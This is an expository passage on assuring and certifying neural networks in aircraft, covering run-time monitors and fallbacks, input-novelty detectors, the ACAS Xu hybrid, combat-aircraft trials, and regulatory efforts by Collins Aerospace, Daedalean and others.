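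The dispute over test results and development reviews is sharpest where people expect one to replace the other. A test on a few thousand independent tracks can show whether the classifier labels 99 airliners in 100 correctly, which no review of its development process could do, but it can't show whether a wrong label will cause an accident less than once in a billion hours. Which of these questions matters depends on how the network is used. Balduzzi and colleagues gave the landing guidance function level C if it advises a pilot and level A if it lands the aircraft by itself. Even at level C, demonstrating the usual limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours by testing alone would take 460,000 hours without such a failure. An applicant therefore has to base part of the safety argument on the pilot's checks or on other equipment that can catch the network's errors.

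## What trials of monitored systems show

If nobody can show that a network makes few enough errors, engineers can add equipment to catch them. A run-time monitor is a conventionally assured component that checks a network's inputs or outputs in operation and can switch to a simpler safe function, the fallback. Control engineers proposed this arrangement in the late 1990s, calling it the Simplex architecture, for controllers that performed well but were too complicated to verify.

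A monitor checks the network's output, so the safety argument no longer depends on why the network went wrong. The monitor stops a bad output whether it came from an opaque weight, a random draw, a rounding difference or an unfamiliar input. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) relates this to DO-178C's concern with unintended functions. The network may still contain such functions, but the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), monitoring is the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

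### One decision cycle in the example cockpit

Suppose the radar updates its track of an aircraft flying at 420 knots. Conventional software first checks that every value is in a possible range and that the track has moved about as far as its speed implies, which is 216 metres in one second. If it has moved only 30 metres in that second, the software marks the data as invalid.

The classifier then returns "helicopter, 0.97". The monitor checks that the answer arrived within the 20 milliseconds allowed and compares the label with a short list of limits, including that no helicopter flies faster than 300 knots. The object is flying faster than that, so the monitor sets a switch to the fallback, and the display shows "unidentified".

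A second later the classifier may output "airliner", which passes the monitor's check. If the switch accepted this label at once, the symbol could flicker between labels, so the monitor might wait for five acceptable outputs in a row.

The monitor consists of a few dozen comparisons. Each one traces to a written requirement, and a handful of tests can reach full structural coverage, so DO-178C works for the monitor as it does for any other program. However, the monitor only rejects impossible labels and cannot identify the track.

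### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The American standards body ASTM International covers this design in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard calls the network a "complex function", meaning any function not developed to accepted aviation standards, and the fallback a "recovery function". ASTM wrote it for drones but says it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft.

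The designer has to build four assured components: the input check, the monitor, the switch and at least one fallback. The standard requires exactly one source of output at any moment. It also has an outer limit, which marks the edge of safe behaviour, and an inner limit, where the monitor has to act to give the fallback time to work. For example, a taxiing aircraft might have to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. If it drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and detecting the problem, switching and stopping take a total of 4 seconds, the monitor has to act before the aircraft is 4 metres off the line. The designer therefore has to quantify every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

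The standard also defines where such a system may operate:

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that one fallback works, and each M is the set in which they have shown that one monitor detects misbehaviour. A situation counts as covered only if it lies in at least one R and at least one M. Outside D, the standard offers no protection, and the designer has to prevent the system from being used there.

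In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this version of the standard, which they helped to write. They include engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center. They say the components around the network need the assurance level that the network's function would otherwise have needed. If a wrong output could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback all need level A. The developer can then replace the network after certification with little new paperwork, which helps with a classifier that needs retraining whenever a new type of drone appears. One of the standard's worked examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, so the design can in principle accommodate online learning.

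ASTM's other main example, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, contains no neural network. The "unassured function" it monitors is the pilot. The system tracks the aircraft's path and the terrain, and when a crash is imminent it takes control, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

### Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs

The speed limit for helicopters applies to the network's output. Some other monitors instead check whether the input is too unlike the training data for the network's answer to be relied on.

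A simple detector stores the average mᵢ and the standard deviation sᵢ of each measurement in the training tracks. For a new track with measurements xᵢ it calculates

d = ((x₁ − m₁)/s₁)² + ((x₂ − m₂)/s₂)² + …

and raises a flag if d is above a limit. If there are three independent measurements that follow normal distributions, a limit of 11.3 flags 1 per cent of familiar tracks. A drone whose measurements lie 0.5, 1 and 4 standard deviations from the average has a d of 17.25, so the detector flags it.

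*Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, by Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, describes two more refined methods for networks with many inputs. Developers can run several networks and check whether they agree, or run one network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off and measure how much its output varies. The second method, Monte Carlo dropout, adds random numbers to a system that had none, so the developer would have to record the seed to keep the system repeatable.

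Forsberg and colleagues also summarise a benchmark by Henne and others, which compared such methods with the network's own scores. Every method was better than the scores at separating right answers from wrong ones, but none was best overall. The methods that needed no repeated random runs rejected more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) reports test results for a complete system in a flight simulator. A network used camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's heading error and distance from the centre line. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the line. After 13 to 19 seconds the researchers began to corrupt the images, for example by simulating darkness, and raised the corruption to full strength within 5 seconds. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

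The monitor almost never triggered the fallback wrongly, even with the risk tolerance as low as 5 per cent. Over 80 per cent of the runs it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The rest would have ended safely anyway, probably because a bad estimate does not always take the aircraft off the runway. These are good results, but a 5 per cent tolerance is far above the limits for dangerous failures in aviation, and the researchers chose the disturbances themselves.

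The results also depend on how often problems occur. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar tracks and 1 per cent of familiar ones. If 100 of 100,000 track updates are unfamiliar, it raises 95 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. In a simulation where something goes wrong in most runs, a much larger share of the same detector's flags would be correct.

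### The wrong label that passes every check

Checks on outputs and detectors of unfamiliar inputs catch different errors, so a careful developer would install both. Some errors still get through:

| Error | Limits on the output | Detector of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A track at 420 knots gets the label "helicopter" | Catch it | May catch it |
| A new drone at 120 knots, with an unusual echo, gets "helicopter" | Miss it | Probably catches it |
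| An ordinary airliner at 450 knots gets "fighter", with a score of 0.98 | Miss it | Misses it |

When a network confidently labels an airliner flying at 450 knots as a fighter, monitors can miss the error. Fighters also fly at that speed, so the label breaks no rule. The track resembles thousands of training tracks, so the detector does not flag it, and the high confidence score gives no warning. The cause might be a batch of mislabelled training examples, or a boundary between labels that training put slightly in the wrong place. Forsberg and colleagues call a confident wrong prediction the most critical outcome for safety.

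Only independent evidence can expose this error. For example, conventional software could compare the classifier's label with the identity that airliners normally transmit by radio. But a pilot needs the classifier most when that signal is missing or may be false.

### Cofer's taxiing trial

Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, led a demonstration in which independent evidence was available. It was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and built on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A network estimated the centre line's position from camera images to guide the steering.

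Three conventional monitors estimated how far the aircraft was from the line. One used GPS velocity, one looked for the painted line with ordinary image processing, and one added up accelerations from the inertial sensors. Software continually selected the monitor with the highest confidence. It then chose whether to command normal speed, slow or halt. The team generated this decision software from formal specifications, with a proof that it matched them.

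The slow command reduces the number of full stops. An aircraft moving at v metres per second and braking at a metres per second squared needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 2, that is 25 metres, and with a heading error of 5 degrees the aircraft drifts about 2.2 metres sideways while stopping. At half the speed, it needs about 6 metres and drifts half a metre. A slower aircraft can therefore safely continue closer to the edge, which allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and the system used the result to decide when to return to normal after a temporary slowdown or stop.

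To test the monitors, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These individual demonstrations show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail.

If GPS can locate the aircraft well enough to overrule the network, it could perhaps guide the steering by itself. The network is most useful where the conventional sensors are poor, which is also where the monitors are weakest. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network.

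### The original table as a fallback for ACAS Xu

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* describes a hybrid version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose neural networks replaced a very large lookup table. The hybrid keeps the networks and adds the parts of the table on which the networks are wrong.

The engineers divided the possible encounters into boxes, with corners at the table's entries. For each box, verification software worked out every advisory the network could give inside it. The network passed if the table also gave each of those advisories at some corner of the box. A fast verifier checked the easy boxes in about a quarter of an hour per design, and exact verifiers took two to three days to check the rest.

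*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a check module that, in flight, first looks for the current encounter among the stored boxes. If the encounter is there, the module uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network. Engineers have already checked where the network is wrong, so the handover points are known before takeoff and the monitor has no detection rate in the usual sense.

The study covered 304,000 boxes, for horizontal manoeuvres with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Storing the failed boxes of the earlier ACAS Xu networks took 974 kilobytes at 24 bytes per box, which works out at about 40,000 boxes, or 13 per cent of the total. Two new network designs each needed only about 4 kilobytes, or some 170 failed boxes. The engineers trained the new networks on the whole table and encouraged overfitting. This was sensible because the table already holds the right answer for every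 encounter, so the networks have nothing else to generalise to, though overfitting would be a serious mistake for the radar classifier.

Later measurements show why the safety net is necessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks agreed with the lookup table in only about 57 to 70 per cent of the states that require an avoidance manoeuvre. Average accuracy hides this because the correct advisory in most encounters is to do nothing.

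The hybrid loses no performance when it switches from the network to the table, because the table is at least as good as the network. Few other applications have such a fallback. For example, nobody has a table that gives the right label for every possible radar track, and if one existed, the aircraft would not need the classifier.

### Learned agents on combat aircraft

Air forces have flown learned software in much less orderly conditions. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force had modified so that experimental software could fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023 the team made 21 test flights with machine-learning agents and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. In September 2023 an agent flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other.

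Several safeguards protected these flights. The X-62A's own control system disconnects experimental software that exceeds preset limits. The agents had to follow the safety rules that human pilots follow in training fights, and safety pilots on board could switch the software off. DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not need to switch it off during the dogfights, but did not disclose who won.

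The German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew Helsing's agent Centaur on a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The opponent on the last flight was a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot in the cockpit could take over. The Gripen E also separates flight-critical software from tactical software, so Saab could install the agent without changing the programs that keep the aircraft flying.

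Both trials relied on a person as the last fallback, which is usual in flight tests of autonomous aircraft, according to Nagarajan and colleagues. The trials show that a learned agent can fight within limits that other equipment enforces, but they provide little evidence of how often it would need rescuing. Even 21 flights without any intervention would be compatible, at 99 per cent confidence, with a need for intervention in almost one flight in five.

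The limits also protected the aircraft without ensuring good tactics. An agent can stay within every limit on height, speed and distance and still turn the wrong way in a fight. In Beacon AI's 2026 tanker trial, the assistant Murdock had no control over the aircraft, so it could not cause harm directly, but its advice could still be wrong.

### When no safe state exists

A monitor needs a safe fallback, such as stopping a taxiing aircraft or pulling up when an aircraft is heading for a hillside. Engineers can calculate in advance when either action will still work, because they know the physics and have a map. Tactical advice often has no such fallback.

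Suppose a pilot uses the classifier's label to decide whether to evade an approaching track. If the display shows "unidentified" and the track is a missile, the pilot loses time he needed. If he treats every unidentified track as a missile, he would turn away from airliners and abandon his mission. The safe choice depends on what the track is, which the classifier was supposed to establish. A monitor can still check that the evasive manoeuvre won't take the aircraft into the ground or another aircraft.

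The same applies to the language model's tactical advice. A track list cannot be used to check an instruction such as "Break left", and giving no advice may be the worst response.

Frequent handovers also cause problems. Stopping on an active runway is hazardous, so Cofer's team tried to minimise unnecessary stops. A classifier that shows "unidentified" for every third track is safe in a narrow sense but nearly useless. Pilots who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. ASTM therefore recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth.

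It also warns them not to use a monitor as a substitute for a well-designed function. Rupert (2022), in *Certification Considerations for Flight Critical Complex Non-traditionally Developed Software*, asks whether developers could skip certifying such software entirely and rely on limiters and monitors. That may be possible in theory, but a poor network would hand over control so often that the aircraft would spend much of its time on the fallback.

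### Who checks the monitor and the fallback?

The fallback can also cause harm. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a network that flies one aircraft in formation with another. Under its requirements, the monitor's corrections must stay within the aircraft's structural limits and, if a person is on board, within what the human body can tolerate. If the monitor fails, control passes automatically to the safety pilot. The pilot must then be alert and have enough time to respond, and both are less likely after many uneventful flights.

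Monitors can also fail because their data is wrong. If the radar reports the wrong speed, a speed check that uses the same radar as the classifier receives the same error and gives little protection. Cofer used three independent estimates of position to address this problem.

Forsberg and colleagues, several of whom worked for Saab, sketched a monitored system for camera-guided landing in 2020. It needed a small network to detect hardware errors in the main one, a detector for uncertain answers, a check against past outputs, a conventional check on the outline of the runway, and a redundant copy of the system. They concluded that a real implementation would be extremely difficult, partly because of the monitors, and that only the most valuable uses of neural networks would justify the effort.

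Checking the fallback in flight, instead of verifying it in advance, may reduce the assurance burden. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the backup controller proposes a complete plan that ends in a safe state. The switch accepts the main controller's next command only if a safe plan would remain available afterwards. Otherwise it carries out the last plan that passed. Both controllers can therefore be unverified neural networks. In simulated groups of F-16s, the design provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checking software and its model of how the aircraft moves still need assurance. The approach also needs a definition of "safe" that a computer can check, which exists for collisions between aircraft but not for most tactical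 advice.

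## What actual certification projects accepted

Proofs, test statistics and monitors help an applicant only if an authority accepts them as evidence, and authorities have done so for few neural networks. Collins Aerospace has agreed with the FAA on how to certify one small advisory function. Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne have sought approval since 2021 for a camera system that spots other aircraft. The most detailed public account describes a hypothetical system that reads airport signs. Its designers worked through the DO-178C objectives one by one, but no authority reviewed the result.

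### A network that reads airport signs

At large airports, red signs carry mandatory instructions, such as where an aircraft must not enter, and yellow signs give information such as locations and directions. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, designed a system that finds these signs in pictures from a forward-facing camera. They considered three uses of the same network:

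| What the system does with a sign | Assurance level |
|---|---|
| Reads it aloud to the pilot, who can also see it | D |
| Warns the pilot at a "do not enter" sign and brakes if he does not react | C |
| Helps to steer an aircraft that taxis by itself | B or A |

The researchers built the level D version first. The network had to process a picture within 100 milliseconds, recognise signs 10 to 30 pixels high, and detect at least 95 per cent of them correctly in normal light and clear visibility. They chose these numbers arbitrarily because they had no real aircraft project to take them from. They used YOLOv2, a well-known network for finding objects in pictures, and froze its weights after training. The network draws a box around each sign and labels it red or yellow, and ordinary text-recognition software reads the words inside the box.

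The researchers found no public collection of airport-sign pictures, so they used the flight simulator FlightGear to generate about 1,000 from four American airports. They kept 500 and used 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for tuning and 30 per cent for testing. They also hand-labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube.

In the normal tests, a detection counted as correct if the label was right and the network's box overlapped the true one by more than half. Further tests used dim light, poor visibility, and objects that had writing on them but were not signs. In dim light or poor visibility, the network could also pass by reporting nothing. Its average precision was above 99 per cent on the simulated and real test pictures combined.

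This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The network did worse on the test pictures at first, so the researchers studied its failures, added training pictures, corrected badly placed boxes and retested until it passed. The final score partly reflects those repairs. The 50 real pictures are also too few to confirm the requirement by themselves. Even with no errors, they would only exclude failure rates above about 9 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. The researchers said they wanted to demonstrate the method, because exhaustive testing on real pictures would be very expensive.

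### Why level D is within reach

The route to level D depends on how the network is classified under DO-178C. In their groundwork for the case study, Dmitriev and colleagues proposed training the network during system design, before software development starts, and then giving it to programmers as a design to implement. They based this proposal on DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for teams that write code from models.

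Under this arrangement the network itself serves as the low-level requirements, for which level D has no objectives. The written requirements and the training pictures serve as high-level requirements, and people can review both. The researchers listed eleven development and verification objectives for level D. They left three to conventional methods, including loading the program onto the aircraft's computer, because a neural network makes no difference to them. They met the others mostly by reviews and tests:

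| Level D objective | How the researchers met it |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Reviewers checked the written requirements and the training pictures |
| High-level requirements trace to system requirements | One written set served as both, and reviewers traced the training pictures to it |
| The program complies with the high-level requirements | Tests on normal pictures |
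| The program is robust | Tests in dim light, in poor visibility and on objects that are not signs |
| Tests cover every high-level requirement | Test pictures went into folders named after the requirements, and reviewers checked the folders |

Nobody had to explain the network's weights, so opacity did not block approval at this level. That seems reasonable when the pilot can also see the sign. But approval then depends heavily on the data review. If someone labels a red sign as yellow and the reviewers miss it, the wrong label becomes part of the requirements, and a network that repeats the mistake meets them. Reviewers can look at all 500 pictures, but they could only sample the 200,000 that Balduzzi and colleagues collected for their landing system.

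### Two networks for level C

Level C adds the objectives for low-level requirements. When a network serves as those requirements, four of the objectives conflict with its opacity. The developer has to identify any low-level requirements that do not follow from the high-level ones, trace the rest back to those, show that the tests cover all the low-level requirements, and measure how many code statements the tests run. The first three would mean explaining what individual weights are for, and the last gives almost no information about a network.

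Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues got round this in *Runway Sign Classifier* with a second network and a monitor. The second network, Faster R-CNN, proposes regions that may contain a sign and then classifies them, whereas YOLOv2 does everything in one pass. A different person built it with a different programming language and training software, and its training pictures came from another simulator, X-Plane. On its own test pictures, Faster R-CNN reached an average precision of 100 per cent.

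The monitor forwards YOLOv2's answer only if both networks give the same label and their boxes overlap enough. The overlap score is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one covers, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The researchers set a generous minimum of 0.32. Two boxes of the same size, each 40 pixels wide, score 0.33 when one is shifted 20 pixels to the side, and still count as agreeing.

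The researchers argued that each network then needs only level D for the complete system to meet level C, because the monitor would catch an error in either one. They analysed 23 further DO-178C and DO-331 objectives that apply at level C, leaving out those for source code. By their count, they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the trained networks instead of the final program, and used the architecture to justify the other five, including the four that conflict with opacity.

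They also restored some traceability through the data. Their requirements for the pictures listed airports, weather conditions, times of day, distances and camera positions. Software linked each picture to the entries it covered and charted the coverage, so a reviewer could see, for example, how many pictures showed a sign in fog.

The design's weak point is errors that both networks make. Both sets of pictures came from simulators and followed the same list of data requirements, so a gap in the list can leave both networks without examples of the same cases. The list already seems to have such a gap, because it asks only for pictures taken from 10 to 16 metres, while the system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. Separate development does not make failures independent, as Butler and Finelli argued about conventional programs. The researchers did not report how often both networks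 were wrong together.

The limit of 0.32 was chosen to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, not according to how many errors the monitor would catch at that setting. The published standard deviation of the overlap scores, 0.54, cannot be right, because scores between 0 and 1 with the reported average of 0.66 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47.

Requiring agreement also makes missed signs more common. If each network independently misses one sign in 50, at least one of them misses nearly one in 25, and the monitor then marks the output invalid. This protects well against braking for a sign that is not there, but the system may give no warning at a real one.

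The researchers left the self-taxiing version, at level B or A, to future work. Nobody has put the level C argument to an authority either. That argument relies on the monitor and the second network to justify the lower level, not on the network being a small part of a system, which EASA does not accept as a reason. It is unclear whether a reviewer would accept two networks trained on similar simulated pictures as sufficiently different.

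### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace took a much simpler function to the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who can ignore poor advice. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, including Cofer of Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a level D function for this trial.

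The FAA handles such novelties through issue papers, which record a certification question that existing guidance does not settle and the answer that the agency and the applicant agree on. Collins started the process by submitting a white paper that covered the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and how the company collected and used them, and test results against the requirements. The FAA approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which sets out how this evidence can show compliance. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment.

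Collins had to provide as much evidence for the neural network as for the rest of the software, even though the network was a small component of a conventional product. In return, the FAA did not ask for more than level D just because the component was a neural network.

Most of the list is evidence about data and performance, so the FAA probably asked about unpredictable generalisation and whether the network meets its requirements. This agrees with what Collins considered difficult. In slides on assurance, Cofer (2023) called the traceability objectives irrelevant to machine learning and asked instead how a developer can show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour.

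Repeatability caused little trouble. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, reported on a panel at a business-aviation convention where Kyle Ford of Collins said the company freezes the model after training and verifying it: "Same input, same output every time." Ford said Collins had worked with the FAA for over a year and that the function was not a new capability, since the goal was to test the certification path.

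An issue paper is an agreement about evidence, and equipment makers still need authorisation for the product itself. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Ford, in Evans's report, said that any aircraft in service uses the function. Both accounts come from people at Collins, and applicants and the FAA do not normally publish issue papers of this kind. Public information therefore does not show how much test data the FAA considered enough, which would be the most useful fact for the next applicant.

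### PilotEye, the long-expected first

PilotEye is more ambitious than the cruise-level adviser. It uses cameras to look for air traffic, including gliders and birds that other traffic systems may not pick up, and alerts the pilot. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne supplies the computer and cockpit display, and Daedalean supplies the neural network. The intended level is C.

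EASA and Daedalean had already analysed visual traffic detection in the second CoDANN report. It covers run-time monitoring, the detection of unfamiliar inputs, the link between the network and the tracking software, hazard assessment and explainability, and has a chapter on GPUs. Most of these subjects concern opacity and unpredictable generalisation, but the GPU chapter suggests that EASA and Daedalean also took numerical or timing variation seriously.

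In December 2021, Avidyne applied for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing type of aircraft. In April 2022 the FAA wrote an issue paper, and EASA wrote its equivalent, a certification review item. In an undated roadmap, Daedalean planned to have level C approval in 2023 and a level B version of its landing guidance, which would fly the aircraft in an emergency, in 2024.

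The expected approval date then moved several times. In May 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne still aimed for FAA approval that year. *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (Warwick) gave a date of late 2024 or early 2025. In June 2025, the aviation news service AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that the company expected approval by the end of the year. That October, AOPA, the US aircraft owners' and pilots' association, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

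In parallel, Daedalean applied to EASA for a supplemental certificate for a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, and planned to start with the Brazilian operator Helisul, according to an earlier report by AIN (2025). Daedalean said that EASA and the FAA were willing to treat the application as a test case for machine learning.

In January 2026 Destinus, which makes cruise missiles and interceptors, announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs (Destinus, 2026). It said the purchase would speed up military uses such as target-seeking sensors. It promised to continue the civil work, but moved Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, to its military programmes. The announcement calls Daedalean's technology "certified" without naming a certificate.

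No approval of PilotEye or Ailumina Vista appears to have become public by autumn 2026, and the companies have not explained the delay. Possible causes include the product's novelty, which Avidyne's founder named as a risk in 2023, the unfinished standard for machine learning, and the new owner's other priorities. Random output is an unlikely cause, since Daedalean says the same image always produces the same result.

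Showing a low enough failure rate is a more likely difficulty. Daedalean reports over 1,200 hours of flight tests for the helicopter version. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in those hours, they would only rule out, at 99 per cent confidence, a rate above about one in 260 hours. The usual limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 hours, so the applicant would also need evidence that the pilot and the other equipment detect the aircraft that the network misses.

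### Research with the FAA, and approvals in Europe and the military

The FAA has also tried out certification methods in research projects. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, a main aim of the landing-guidance study by Balduzzi and colleagues was to find out whether the W-shaped process could inform FAA policy. In a newer FAA report, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the Overarching Properties to a system that uses AI to line an aircraft up with a runway. They argued for its safety from explicit premises and used safety assessments to look for failures specific to AI. Neither project led to the approval of a product, nor was it meant to.

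In Europe, EASA can approve early applications case by case, using special conditions and certification review items based on its Concept Paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several aircraft and equipment makers had applied this way, and that the first formal approvals were due by the end of 2025. There is no sign that any were granted. AVweb's September 2026 report on EASA's rules mentioned no approved product, though a low-level function could have been approved without publicity.

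Military approvals are harder to trace because air forces have little reason to announce them. The public record consists mainly of trials, such as those of the X-62A and the Gripen E, and a successful trial does not mean an authority has accepted the software for service.

In a paper exercise for military certification, Capdevila Llompart applied EASA's objectives to a camera system that guides air-to-air refuelling. She found gaps that the civil guidance did not fill, so she proposed a NATO standardisation agreement. Military software may have to identify targets, work with weapons and support evasive manoeuvres. A fighter's radar classifier would do some of these things, so its developer could use the civil evidence but would still need to agree much of the assessment with the military authority.

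### Frozen networks, low levels and a pilot who decides

In each of these projects the developers froze the network before seeking acceptance. They trained the networks on examples with known answers, except for the cruise-level adviser, which they could at least compare with the algorithm it replaced. None of the projects that reached an authority went above level C, and in all of them a pilot made the decisions. The sign recogniser's automatic brake comes closest to an exception, but the pilot can override it.

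These choices make repeatability easy, which helps to explain why the evidence in these projects was mostly about data, performance and traceability. They also mean that we can infer little about harder functions from the FAA's agreement with Collins. The agency prefers to begin with narrow advisory uses and learn from them, so the applicants picked functions that were likely to succeed. Agreement on a level D function shows that an applicant can supply acceptable evidence of this kind, but not how much more an authority would want at level B, where the network's error could be dangerous before anybody notices.

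If a classifier in the cockpit assistant only colours a symbol, it resembles the system that reads signs aloud. If its label triggers an evasive manoeuvre, it resembles the self-taxiing system, which the researchers have not yet attempted.

None of these projects involved a system much like the language model. Reviewers could compare a box around a sign or a recommended altitude with a correct answer and count the errors. The same method would work for a language model that only chooses among approved messages, but not for one that answers open questions. Neither kind appears to have gone through an issue paper or a certification review item.

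Each project concerns one frozen version, so the projects also leave open how to approve an update. On the panel that Evans reported, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation suggested that developers might one day update a trained model periodically without full recertification. He added that regulators and industry still have to work out the process together.
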